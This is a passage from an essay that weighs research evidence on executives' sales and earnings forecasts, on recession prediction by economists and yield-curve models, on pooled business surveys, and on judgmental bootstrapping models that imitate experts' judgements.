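The correction also doesn't help very much. If a fraction *b* of each error recurs the next year, and errors stay about the same size, the correction reduces the mean squared error by about *b*². For the Italian companies that is 0.32², or about 10%, which would lower the typical error from 18% to 17%. In a fuller model by Ma and colleagues, managers' slow reaction to news accounts for about 12% of the variance in errors, and about 85% is surprise that no forecaster with the same information could have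 avoided.

*Do Managerial Forecasting Biases Matter?* (Ma, Sraer and Thesmar, 2018) used the annual sales forecasts that listed American companies publish.

| | Very small US businesses | Italian companies with 20 or more employees | Listed US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period forecast | next three months | current year | current year |
| Average forecast | 16% too high | 1% too high | 2% too low |
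| Standard deviation of errors | 89% | 18% | 9% |
| Part of an error that recurs in the next forecast | 26% | 32% | 18% |
| Cut in mean squared error from correcting for this | about 7% | about 10% | about 3% |

Executives at larger companies make smaller errors, but their companies also have steadier sales, so the table does not prove that they forecast better. Among the Italian companies, errors recurred in every size group, if anything slightly more in the biggest.

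Errors may repeat because some managers are always hopeful or always gloomy, or because some are slow to change their minds after a surprise. Both reasons seem to apply, since the share of an error that recurred fell from 32% to 17% when Ma and colleagues allowed for a permanent bias at each company.

A correction that works in one country may fail in another. Botsis, Görtz and Sakellaris (2020), in *Quantifying Qualitative Survey Data*, studied 799 Greek manufacturers and found that only errors in the top and bottom 18% were predictable. In the model they offer as an explanation, a large error tends to be followed by one in the opposite direction, which is the opposite of the Italian pattern. A formula fitted to Italian companies could therefore make such forecasts worse. The Greek figures are less certain, though, because companies said only whether they expected sales to rise, fall or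 stay the same, and the researchers had to estimate the numbers.

### What the errors cost

Poor forecasts lead companies to invest too much or too little. Ma and colleagues estimated that a typical Italian company invests about 10% less after fairly good news about its productivity, and about 17% more after fairly bad news, than it would if its managers forecast rationally. But they estimated that rational forecasts would make the average company worth only 0.65% more and raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.1%.

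These costs are small because profit changes little when a company is close to its best size. Near that size, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so a company that is 20% too big loses about four times as much as one that is 10% too big. In a simplified version of the model, even perfect foresight of next year's sales would raise productivity by only about 1.15%.

If that is right, a statistical model that corrected managers' forecasts would add little value, and so would an executive who was unusually good at predicting sales. But the model behind this finding contains no recessions and no limits on what companies can borrow. It therefore cannot measure the value of a forecast that saves a company from bankruptcy, which is the kind that defenders of chief executives have in mind.

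Bloom and colleagues study small businesses. In their simulation, companies as biased as those in their data earn 14% less profit per unit of capital than unbiased ones but hold 16% more capital, so total profit hardly changes. Average capital times average profit per unit is about 0.055 for both the unbiased companies (0.455 × 0.121) and the biased ones (0.530 × 0.104). However, Bloom and colleagues also cite a separate calculation by David Thesmar, one of the researchers on the Italian study, that better forecasts could raise profits in their sample by about 11%.

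In *Heterogeneous Firm Expectations and Misallocation*, Gautier, Hubert and Martin-Baillon (2025) followed more than 6,000 French manufacturers whose leaders answer a compulsory quarterly survey. When companies underestimated demand, an extra euro of equipment would have earned them 5.4% more than when they forecast correctly, a sign that they had bought too little. The gap lasted five years, and a similar one for labour lasted four. But the researchers estimate that the resulting productivity loss is only about 11% of the loss caused by companies' difficulty in raising money.

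### Better-managed companies

In Britain, better-managed companies tend to make better forecasts. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of more than 20,000 companies from 2017 and 2020, and scored management on twelve questions about practices such as tracking performance, setting targets and rewarding staff. Companies at the 90th percentile of management score forecast their own sales growth with an error about 3.5 percentage points smaller than companies at the 10th percentile, compared with an average error of 17.4 points. They also forecast the growth of the British economy better, but only by 0.28 points, compared with an average error of 5.9. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for company size, age, industry, ownership and managers' education.

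Better-managed companies made more accurate forecasts, but this is a correlation and may partly reflect when the surveys took place. They followed the Brexit vote and the first Covid lockdown, when the average company was too pessimistic. Better-managed companies expected faster growth, and the researchers accept that this is part of the reason their forecasts were more accurate. After a boom, the same optimism might have made their forecasts less accurate.

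If good management does cause better forecasts, that also weakens the defence, because forecasting skill would then come from tracking performance and setting targets rather than from an executive's feel for the market. Koury and others consider this routine administration the least valuable part of the job and are willing to hand it over to AI.

The companies also predicted their own sales less accurately than GDP, the total output of the economy. The median miss was 8.9 points for sales and 7.2 for GDP, even though GDP was extraordinarily hard to predict in 2020. A single company's sales vary more than GDP, and inside knowledge does not make up for the difference.

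### Knowing the company and knowing the economy

Executives seem to give too much weight to what they know about their own company and too little to what everyone knows about the economy. Born, Enders and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Expectations and News*, found this in surveys of Italian and German companies and call it an "island illusion". According to VoxEU, German companies tend to produce more over the next three months than they had forecast when the ifo index, a monthly measure of German business sentiment, is unexpectedly good. They also tend to produce less than they forecast when they have just raised their forecast. A formula could correct both mistakes by raising companies' forecasts a little after good news about the economy and lowering forecasts that have just gone up.

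This appears to contradict the Italian finding that managers react too slowly to surprises in their own sales, but last year's sales are published, while a change in a forecast may reflect things only the managers know. Ma, Sraer and Thesmar estimated that American managers react too little to public news and too much to private information, which would fit both results. If so, executives misuse the private information on which the defence relies.

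Many large listed companies forecast their own earnings per share, and financial analysts at banks and research firms forecast the same figure, so their accuracy can be compared. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that analysts were more accurate when a company's earnings followed economy-wide factors such as GDP and energy costs. Managers were more accurate when the company had unusually high stocks of unsold goods or spare capacity, or was making a loss. Neither had an advantage when earnings followed the industry.

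Where managers' forecasts were more accurate, the results depended partly on their own next decisions, such as when to cut the price of unsold stock. This advantage is real, but it comes from knowing their own plans rather than from foresight about the market. Outsiders without access to the company's order books were better at predicting the effect of the economy, the subject on which defenders claim the most for executives.

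In the sales data used by Ma, Sraer and Thesmar, companies forecast their own sales more accurately than analysts did. The companies' forecasts were about 2% too low on average, and their errors had a standard deviation of 9%. The analysts' forecasts had almost no average error, but the standard deviation was 11%. The companies' mean squared error was therefore about 30% lower (85 against 121). Inside knowledge does seem to help with sales, although companies choose whether to publish a forecast and may prefer to do so when their sales are easy to predict. The comparison does not include a statistical model as a baseline.

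### Forecasts made during a recession

The best evidence in executives' favour comes from the recession of December 2007 to June 2009. Maslar, Serfling and Shaikh (2021), in *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that managers' earnings forecasts became more accurate relative to analysts' during downturns. According to their post of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which covers more than 60,000 forecasts from 2002 to 2017, this relative accuracy rose by about 6.5% in the recession. Investors seemed to notice, as share prices reacted over 28% more strongly to a given amount of news in managers' forecasts than in normal times. Most of the extra reaction was to bad news, and prices did not bounce back in the following weeks, as they would have if investors had panicked.

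Jiang, Habib and Gong (2015) found in *Business Cycle and Management Earnings Forecasts* that managers' forecasts have larger errors and are less precise in recessions. So forecasting becomes harder for everybody, but managers cope better than analysts.

This is compatible with the finding that analysts are better at judging the effect of the economy. Once a recession has started, outsiders can read about it in the newspapers, but they cannot see which of a company's customers have stopped paying, or which factories its managers have decided to close. The 6.5% also describes forecasts that managers made during the recession, not forecasts that a recession was coming. It comes from a single recession, which began in the financial system and may not resemble the next one.

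### Forecasts that are meant to persuade

A defender of executives' judgement could reply that all these studies wrongly treat a chief executive's forecast as a best guess. A founder who predicts record sales may be trying to inspire the staff, and a company that publishes a cautious forecast may be trying to make its eventual results look good.

Published forecasts are clearly not always managers' best estimates. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023) surveyed 357 managers of listed companies for *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*. Managing analysts' expectations was among the most common reasons they gave for publishing forecasts. The published version of the study, by Call, Hribar and Skinner, reports that most companies publish forecasts that are more cautious than their internal ones. This probably explains at least part of the 2% by which listed companies underestimate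 their sales. It also means that comparing published forecasts with analysts' forecasts may understate what managers know. But caution does not explain why the same managers were also poorly calibrated about how accurate their published forecasts were.

The reply is weaker for the small American businesses, because their forecasts were private, so there were no investors to steer and no staff to inspire. The prize experiment suggests that some owners were still keeping up their own spirits, because their optimism nearly vanished when honesty paid well. But removing the optimism barely improved the forecasts. Deliberate optimism could explain why the average forecast was too high, but not why some owners were always far too low or why so many results fell outside the ranges that owners gave.

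Optimism may still be good for business. Bloom and colleagues found that over-optimistic owners later employed more people than others did. This could mean that optimism makes companies grow, or that optimistic owners hire staff they do not need. The British researchers lean towards the second view, because companies with larger forecast errors were less likely to survive and had slower profit growth. This is not strong evidence either, since a company that suddenly loses its biggest customer will have both a large forecast error and a bad year.

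Even if optimism motivates people, a company can keep its target separate from its forecast. The chief executive can announce a target of 20% growth to the sales team while the finance department plans its borrowing around a forecast of 8%. Setting the target is then a matter of leadership, and the company can take the forecast from whichever person or formula has the smaller errors.

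## How professional forecasters and simple models do at turning points

In January 2008, economists expected the American economy to grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by almost 3%. Executives who failed to see that recession coming made the same mistake as the experts, and a fair test would not demand something that nobody can do. But step three of the defence compares executives with models, so it matters how well models and professional forecasters do at turning points.

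### Five recessions out of 153

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Their private forecasts are averages published by Consensus Economics, a company that regularly polls economists. In the study, a recession is any year in which a country's output fell, and there were 153 in 1,306 yearly observations (12%). A recession counts as forecast if the economists' average growth forecast was below zero.

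| When economists made the forecast | Recessions they forecast, out of 153 | False alarms in the 1,153 other years | Share of recession forecasts that were right | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 4.8 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 76% | 2.0 |
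| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 78% | 0.4 |

Economists identified most recessions only after the recession year had begun. By October of that year they were mainly describing what had already happened, and they still missed 35 recessions.

Economists forecast five recessions by April of the year before, all of them in 2008 or later. They forecast none of the 70 recessions before 2008 that early. From 2008, some countries' output fell for several years in a row, as Greece's did until 2013. Some of the five may therefore have been forecasts that a slump would continue, which is easier than predicting a turning point.

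The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has its own economists following each country, did no better. It forecast six of the 153 downturns in April of the year before they occurred, and its errors closely matched those of the private economists. The IMF's record looks even worse in a count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), which found that it had projected fewer than a quarter of the downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year they occurred. That count includes tiny economies such as Nauru, which probably explains some of the difference.

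An and colleagues' scoring is a little unfair to economists. Suppose an economist sees a 35% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 65% chance that it will grow by 3%. The weighted average is growth of 1.25%, so the economist publishes that and is marked wrong if the recession comes. But the scoring does not explain the earliest misses. Until about the middle of the year before a recession, economists' forecasts were almost the same as for any other year, so they had not even raised their odds of a recession.

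Economists also revise their forecasts gradually. When they revised a forecast by one point between October and the following April, they tended to revise it by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the next October. If they had used all the news at once, the first revision would not have predicted the second. A formula could use this pattern to improve their forecasts, but it would help least in recessions, when companies most need it, because the further revision in those years was only about 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

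An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack information or good models, fear being wrong alone, or be slow to accept bad news. Fear of predicting a recession that never comes cannot fully explain their errors, because economists missed booms too. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low.

### Why a good signal is usually wrong

Recessions are hard to call partly because they are uncommon. Suppose a recession starts in 12% of years, and a signal catches 80% of them but also sounds in 20% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, the results would be:

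| | Signal sounds | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession starts | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| No recession | 176 | 704 | 880 |
| Total | 272 | 728 | 1,000 |

The signal sounds 272 times and is right 96 times, or about 35% of the time. That is probably much lower than most people would expect from a signal that catches four recessions in five. False alarms outnumber correct calls because ordinary years are so much more common than recession years.

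Catching every recession would raise the share of warnings that are correct from 35% to only 41% (120 of 296). Halving the false alarms while still catching 80% of recessions would raise it to 52% (96 of 184). A forecaster who wants people to believe the next warning should therefore work on reducing false alarms first.

A signal that is wrong two times out of three can still be worth having. Suppose that holding extra cash costs a company €1 million a year and saves it €5 million in a year when a recession starts. Holding the cash is then worthwhile if the chance of a recession is above 20%. The chance is usually 12%, which is too low, but it rises to 35% when there is a signal. If the company held extra cash only in years with a signal, it would spend €272 million over 1,000 years and save €480 million. If it waited until a recession was more likely than not, it would never act on the signal.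 The absence of a signal is also useful, because the chance of a recession is then only about 3%.

### The gap between long and short interest rates

The best-known recession signal comes from the bond market. The American government usually pays a higher interest rate to borrow for ten years than for three months. Economists call the difference the term spread or yield spread, and the line that plots interest rates against the length of the loan is the yield curve. When the central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation, the spread shrinks and sometimes turns negative, which is called an inversion. Higher rates slow the economy only after several quarters, so an inversion tends to come well before a recession.

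Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, tested whether the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates could predict falls in American output better than professional economists. Since 1968 the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked a panel, typically of about 34 people, for the probability that output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Rudebusch and Williams compared these forecasts with a model that turned the previous quarter's gap into a probability. They re-estimated the model every quarter using only the data a forecaster would have had at the time.

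They scored each probability against 1 if output fell and 0 if it did not. The table gives the root mean squared error for 1968 to 2007, where lower is better. The last column shows the economists' skill score with the model as the baseline.

| Quarter forecast | Economists | Interest-rate model | Economists' skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.261 | 0.313 | 0.30 |
| One ahead | 0.291 | 0.296 | 0.03 |
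| Two ahead | 0.313 | 0.303 | −0.07 |
| Three ahead | 0.330 | 0.307 | −0.16 |
| Four ahead | 0.342 | 0.311 | −0.21 |

The economists judged the present more accurately than the model did, but the model was better at forecasting the following year. Only the model's advantage three and four quarters ahead was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Neither the model nor the economists were very good at predicting declines in output a year ahead. Output fell in 19 of the 154 quarters, so a forecaster who always put the chance of a decline at 12% would have had a root-mean-square error of about 0.33. The model did slightly better than that and the economists slightly worse. The 12% figure is calculated from the whole period, so forecasters could not have known it at the time.

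Economists seem not to have learned from the model, although researchers had publicised the yield curve's record by the late 1980s. When Rudebusch and Williams combined the two sets of forecasts for 1988 to 2007, the best mixture was almost entirely the economists' forecast for the current quarter and entirely the model's for four quarters ahead. One of the economists' faults was that they kept putting the chance of recession at about 20% through the long expansions of the period. Their forecasts still did poorly when missed recessions were given four times the weight of false alarms.

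Later researchers got similar results. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, added the recession of 2007–09 and varied the dates and the definition of output, and the model still outperformed the professional forecasters. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions in the United States*, extended the test to the end of 2023 and found that the yield spread still did relatively well at the survey's longer horizons.

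### The false alarm of 2022

Rudebusch and Williams noted that forecasters often acknowledged the yield curve's good record of predicting recessions but argued that it did not apply this time. Forecasters who made that argument in 2022 were right, because no recession followed the curve's inversion.

According to the bank BMO, ten-year interest rates fell below three-month rates 6 to 17 months before each of the seven recessions between 1969 and the pandemic. They did so again in November 2022, which pointed to a recession starting by April 2024, but none came. The chief executives who told pollsters in autumn 2022 that they were preparing for a recession made the same mistake as the model.

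*The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (Chinn, 2026) counts a probability above 33% as a recession warning. A model fitted to data from 1960 to 2018 gave a warning for every recession except the pandemic one, and a false alarm for 2024. After Chinn refitted it to include the recent years, it still gave the false alarm but no longer gave a warning for the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 or 2007–09. The original model's record overstates its accuracy, because the recessions it caught were the ones Chinn had used to fit it. There have been so few recessions that one long false alarm can change a model's estimates enough to make it miss earlier ones.

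Chinn and Laurent Ferrara have since looked for the cause. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession*, reports that the term spread explains about 33% of the variation in the pre-2020 data and 26% in the full data. Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, accounts for the missing recession in both the United States and Germany. This makes sense because many Americans had fixed their loans at the low rates of 2020 and 2021. But the explanation came after the event, and with so few recessions to fit, adding some extra variable will nearly always remove a single mistake.

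Two things make it more believable. Chinn and Ferrara took the idea from research published in 2020, before the false alarm. In January 2023, before the outcome was known, Kiley (2023) warned in a Federal Reserve paper that models relying on the yield curve alone overstate the risk of recession, usually by a little but by a lot in 2022. So a better model was available at the time, though a company would have had to pick it out from several that disagreed.

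Newer methods also give false alarms. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses among many warning rules by how well they would have performed on later data. In a simulation from 1978 onwards, it detected all six American recessions but mistook the slowdown in the job market in 2023–24 for a seventh. Six correct detections out of seven is far better than the 35% in the example, although detecting a recession that has begun is easier than forecasting one a year ahead. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) tested a classifier on data from 2005 to 2025 after training it on earlier years. The classifier warned of recessions about five months before they began, on average, but gave four false alarms in a period with only two recessions.

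Phillips (2026) reported in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* that investors were watching the yield curve again in September 2026 because of its record.

### What human forecasters do better

People have done best against models at forecasting inflation. In 2007 Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei compared survey forecasts of American inflation with forecasts from models that used past inflation, measures of economic activity, or interest rates. The surveys were more accurate, and combining them with the models' forecasts hardly improved them. The interest-rate models, which are useful for forecasting recessions, did relatively poorly.

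Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright ran a larger contest in 2013 and also found that surveys beat models, often by a wide margin. But a very simple rule did about as well as the surveys. It drew a smooth path from the forecasters' estimate of inflation in the current quarter to their estimate for the long run. This suggests that the experts' advantage lay in knowing where inflation stood and where it would settle. This knowledge doesn't help much when inflation suddenly changes course. In early 2021, respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected inflation of about 2% for the year, but it was nearly 7%.

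People also judge the state of the economy in the current quarter well, even though official figures arrive late and statisticians revise them for years. The committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Economists can read about strikes, layoffs and bank failures before the official figures arrive, whereas Rudebusch and Williams gave their model only the previous quarter's interest rates.

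The model in *Nowcasting Recession Risk*, which also uses financial conditions, closes most of that gap. It identifies downturns about as well as the Survey of Professional Forecasters does and is better at identifying when the economy is still growing, so it gives fewer false alarms.

The surveys' strength also comes from the group rather than its boldest members. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, studied the forecasts of American growth that more than 270 economists gave Bloomberg after each quarter ended but before the official estimate came out. Pedersen treated the median forecast as the baseline and each economist's distance from it as that economist's judgement. Between 2000 and 2022, this judgement improved accuracy for fewer than a third of them. Economists who forecast above the median for the first official estimate also tended to do so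 for the next two, as though they had settled on a view and kept to it. The median already contains everyone's judgement, so the study does not show that judgement is useless, but it weakens the case for Koury's maverick, whose value lies in disagreeing with everybody else.

### Analysts and machines when a shock arrives

Defenders of human judgement often say that it is most useful when the past stops being a guide. Ye (2025) tested a similar claim in *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, using financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings in 47 countries. Ye trained machine-learning models on public data and compared their forecasts with the analysts' during more than 200 economic shocks, from the 2008 financial crisis to national currency crises.

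Analysts did better than the machines at forecasting near-term earnings at the start of a shock. Ye attributes this to soft information, which analysts pick up from context or conversations and which is not in the public data. The advantage faded as the analysts' forecasts became more biased and erratic. Early in the pandemic, for example, analysts expected a quick recovery and did better than the machines, but as it went on they grew pessimistic and the machines did better.

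This supports the view that people cope better than models with the unexpected. But their advantage appeared only after the trouble had started, as it did with managers' earnings forecasts in the 2007–09 recession.

The second draft of *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) explains that its models were meant to allow a consistent comparison across countries, not to be the most powerful available. Ye retrained each country's model every year on the previous five years of data. Five years often pass without a recession, so a model may have to forecast one without having been trained on any. Between 1985 and 2024, analysts were more accurate than the models on forecasts of up to a year, although the gap was narrowing.

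The two drafts disagree about where people have an advantage over machines. The first places it in countries with poor public data, where inside knowledge fills the gaps. The second finds that analysts do relatively better where data are plentiful and companies are open. It cites a 2018 European reform that cut analysts' pay and the number of companies they covered, after which their forecasts worsened relative to the machines'. Both drafts are preliminary, and until Ye or someone else resolves the conflict, a company cannot tell from them whether better data would make its human forecasters more or less valuable.

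### Adding up what companies know

Executives know their own companies' orders but can learn little from them about total orders across the economy. Suppose a recession cuts orders by 4%, while each company's orders also move by about 18% for reasons of its own, which was the typical size of the forecast errors at the Italian companies. An executive who sees a 4% fall cannot tell it from an ordinary bad month. But if 400 executives report their orders and the company-specific changes are unrelated, those changes mostly cancel out. They move the average by only about 18 ÷ √400, or 0.9%, so a 4% fall stands out.

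Business surveys turn managers' answers into numbers every month. The Institute for Supply Management asks American purchasing managers, who are mostly middle managers, whether new orders, production, employment and other measures are higher, the same or lower than a month ago. It adds the percentage who answer "higher" to half the percentage who answer "the same". If 30% say higher, 50% the same and 20% lower, the result is 55. A result above 50 means more managers reported a rise than a fall. The purchasing managers' index averages five of these results. In Germany, the ifo institute asks about 9,000 companies how business is now and how they expect it to be in six months.

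These questions need no theory of the economy. A purchasing manager only has to know whether the company ordered more steel.

Pooled survey answers improve models, though mostly over short horizons. Kajal Lahiri and George Monokroussos reported in 2013 that the purchasing managers' indices improve estimates of American growth in the current quarter when they come out at the start of the month, before other monthly figures. Robert Lehmann reviewed research on the ifo survey and found that the survey is a strong indicator of German output in the current and next quarters. The surveys are therefore more useful for estimating current conditions than for forecasting far ahead, which fits the pattern in the economists' own forecasts.

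Business surveys also give false alarms. The purchasing managers' index for American manufacturing stayed below 50, which indicates contraction, for 16 months from November 2022, but the country had no recession. Manufacturing is a small part of the American economy, so the survey answers may have been accurate about factories.

Even the managers who supply the answers do not make full use of the total, as the island illusion among German companies showed.

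Some companies' forecasts matter more than others because their results show where the economy is going. Investors call these companies bellwethers. In *On the Usefulness and Production of Bellwether Firms' Management Earnings Forecasts*, Tseng (2015) looked for companies with many business connections whose earnings closely followed the total earnings of all companies. On average, total earnings explained only 11% of the variation in a company's earnings. The companies that qualified tended to make or buy basic goods in large industries that rise and fall with the economy, such as chemicals in the 1990s and semiconductors later.

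Between 1996 and 2010, bellwethers' earnings forecasts helped to predict growth in GDP and in total company earnings over the next four quarters, while other companies' forecasts did not. Bellwethers' forecasts from the last month of a quarter helped to predict growth, but those from the first month did not. Small bellwethers' forecasts were also more informative than those of large ones, which are more diversified. These patterns suggest that the managers were learning from their own sales.

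This is the longest horizon at which any executives' forecasts seem to help predict the economy, but the evidence is fragile. The period contains only two American recessions. Tseng's method of identifying bellwethers, the companies that follow the economy, is noisy, and the predictions of growth did not hold up in the same way when Tseng identified them by share prices instead. Bellwethers also publish forecasts less often than other companies, so a model that relied on them would often lack new data.

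Another way to pool what companies know is to read their announcements. In *News-based forecasts of macroeconomic indicators*, Feuerriegel and Gordon (2018) counted the words in 80,813 company announcements and used them to forecast economic indicators up to 24 months ahead. They report considerably smaller errors than models that used only the indicator's past values. Their quarterly data had 536 different terms and sometimes only 71 observations to learn from, so they had to guard against accidental patterns. They also compared 63 models (21 combinations of method and input, each in three versions), and with that many, one may have done best by luck.

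In all these cases the useful knowledge comes from managers, but a statistician or a model does the forecasting. Executives may not know when the economy will turn, but they seem to know how much a downturn would hurt their own company. In *When Micro Firms Speak Macro*, Holstead, Kalay and Sadka (2022) counted how often American companies mentioned things like GDP and interest rates in their annual reports between 1995 and 2019. The companies that mentioned them most had earnings that followed GDP more closely, and the count identified these companies better than the usual statistical measures did. Outside analysts also forecast their earnings more accurately than those of other companies.

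## Building a model that imitates an executive

A model of the judge is a formula that researchers fit to a person's past judgements and then use in the person's place. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, gives an early example. Around 1917, experts rated ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. A researcher named Hughes asked them to rate 500 ears and fitted a formula to their ratings. The formula closely imitated the experts' ratings, but the ratings had little to do with how much corn the fields later yielded. The formula also showed that the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

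Researchers soon found, however, that such formulas often predict events better than the people they copy.

### How to fit the formula

Suppose a company wants to copy the way its production manager decides how much to make each month. Armstrong's advice comes down to these steps:

1. Ask the manager, and others who do similar work, what information they use. People do not always know, so the list should include anything that might influence them. An interviewer may believe that only job skills count and still react to a candidate's accent.
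2. Choose a few of these pieces of information, which psychologists call cues, and express them as numbers. Regression, the usual statistical method, can seldom handle more than about five.
3. Collect the manager's decisions in at least 20 invented cases or more than 100 real ones. The cases should vary a lot.
4. Use regression to find the weights that bring the formula's answers as close as possible to the manager's. What happened afterwards plays no part.
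5. Drop any cue whose weight has the opposite sign to the one the manager believes in.

The resulting formula might be output = 20 + 0.9 × expected orders − 0.5 × stock. With expected orders of 200 and stock of 60, it gives 170. If the manager chose 185 that month after an angry call from a customer, the formula leaves out the extra 15. That is an improvement if the call was merely unpleasant, but a mistake if it signalled rising demand.

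### Bowman's factory managers

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, applied this idea to managers who plan production and staffing, and illustrated it with half a dozen cases. These included ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint plants around Boston, according to Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*. Bowman thought that experienced managers give each cue about the right weight on average, but that moods and irrelevant events distort individual decisions. A rule that uses the manager's own average weights should therefore do better than the manager. It might even beat a mathematically optimal rule, because that rule is optimal only for a simplified picture of the factory.

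Bowman's argument depends on how costs rise as a manager's decisions move away from the best one. If costs rise with the square of the distance, the average excess cost is proportional to the manager's squared bias plus the variance of the decisions. For example, if the best output is 100 tonnes, the excess cost of a decision might be €1 times the square of its distance from 100.

| | Average decision | Standard deviation | Average excess cost, manager | Excess cost, manager's own average rule |
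|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 102 | 8 | 4 + 64 = €68 | €4 |
| Manager B | 110 | 4 | 100 + 16 = €116 | €100 |

Replacing Manager A with a formula removes 94% of the excess cost, but replacing Manager B removes only 14%. Remus showed that erratic decisions cost more than biased ones only if the bias is smaller than one standard deviation, as it is for A.

Later tests supported the method but not Bowman's confidence that bias is unimportant. Remus had 107 American undergraduates each run a company in a business game for eight rounds. Linear formulas described their decisions well, and the players who finished lower were both more erratic and more biased. Earlier laboratory studies of production planning had also linked both faults to poor results. However, Bowman's theory was about experienced managers, who may be less biased than students new to a game.

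*Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (Kunreuther, 1969) tested the other assumption, that departures from the formula are mistakes, by comparing a real electronics firm's production plans with a rule based on its manager's average behaviour. The rule did considerably better than the manager's first plans, which were made with little information about future sales. But the manager did clearly better than the rule when revising those plans after reliable news about sales of particular items. These revisions departed from the manager's usual pattern for good reason, because they took account of news that the rule had no way to use.

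### Clinicians, admissions committees and a hockey team

Psychologists worked on the same idea separately. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used a personality questionnaire to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Armstrong reports that the formulas were more accurate than 79% of the clinicians when Goldberg used 123 patients to fit them.

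Robyn Dawes did the same with a graduate school's admissions committee. In 1971 he brought the scattered research together and called the method bootstrapping, because forecasters seemed to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. Statisticians use that word for something else, so others call it judgmental bootstrapping.

In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan put the cues from four earlier studies on the same scale and gave each one equal weight. These formulas predicted better than the models of the judges, so the judges' sense of how much each cue matters was less useful than treating all the cues as equally important. The judges still contributed by knowing which cues matter and whether each is a good or a bad sign.

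Armstrong counted eleven published comparisons, in which the model of the judge was more accurate than the unaided experts in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Three further studies found that such models improved companies' production decisions. But nearly all the research on forecasting compared many people or companies at one time instead of following one series through time, so it contains little evidence about turning points.

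Ed Snider, owner of the Philadelphia Flyers ice hockey team, told Armstrong on a flight in the early 1970s that the team chose its players with such a model. The managers had resisted until a two-year experiment convinced them. Snider was not worried that rivals would copy the method, because "they have too much confidence in their own judgment."

### What the formula leaves out

The lens model, which builds on work by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains when the copy will do better than the original. Its equation splits a person's accuracy into parts:

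r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. The other terms come from two formulas that use the same cues, one fitted to the outcomes and the other to the person's judgements.

- **Re** is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the outcomes. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from these cues.
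- **Rs** is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the person's actual judgements. It measures how consistently the person follows a rule based on these cues.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the person weights the cues as reality does.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the person's departures from the rule tend to be in the right direction.

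The model of the judge applies the person's rule with perfect consistency, so its Rs is 1. The second term of the equation is then zero, and the model's accuracy is G·Re.

Suppose an executive forecasts the sales of many products from their prices and last year's sales, with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.7. If C is 0, the executive's forecasts have a correlation with the outcome of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.38, while the model's have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The model does better because the executive's departures from it are only noise.

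Now suppose C is 0.4, because the executive also talks to customers and knows which products they are tired of. The second half of the equation adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.23. The executive now scores 0.61 and beats the model, which still scores 0.54. C stands for knowledge the model lacks, which may come from information outside the cues or from combining the cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot. In this example the executive beats the model when C is above about 0.28.

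Koury and other defenders of chief executives are in effect claiming that C is large. The equation also shows that a model of the judge improves little on the judge when outcomes are hard to predict. If Re were only 0.2, as it might be for share prices, and C were 0, the executive would score 0.13 and the model 0.18.

### How large the gain is

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that these models improve judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Camerer argued that people can therefore use them even without recorded outcomes, which is when they are most useful.

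*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected almost 320,000 judgements from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks. On average, judges' correlation with the outcome was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. C, the correlation between what linear models of the judge and of the outcome leave unexplained, averaged only 0.05, but it was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was 0.13 when people had to find or interpret the information themselves and 0.03 when researchers gave it to them. Executives are experienced and find much of their own information, so they are among the judges on whom such models improve least.

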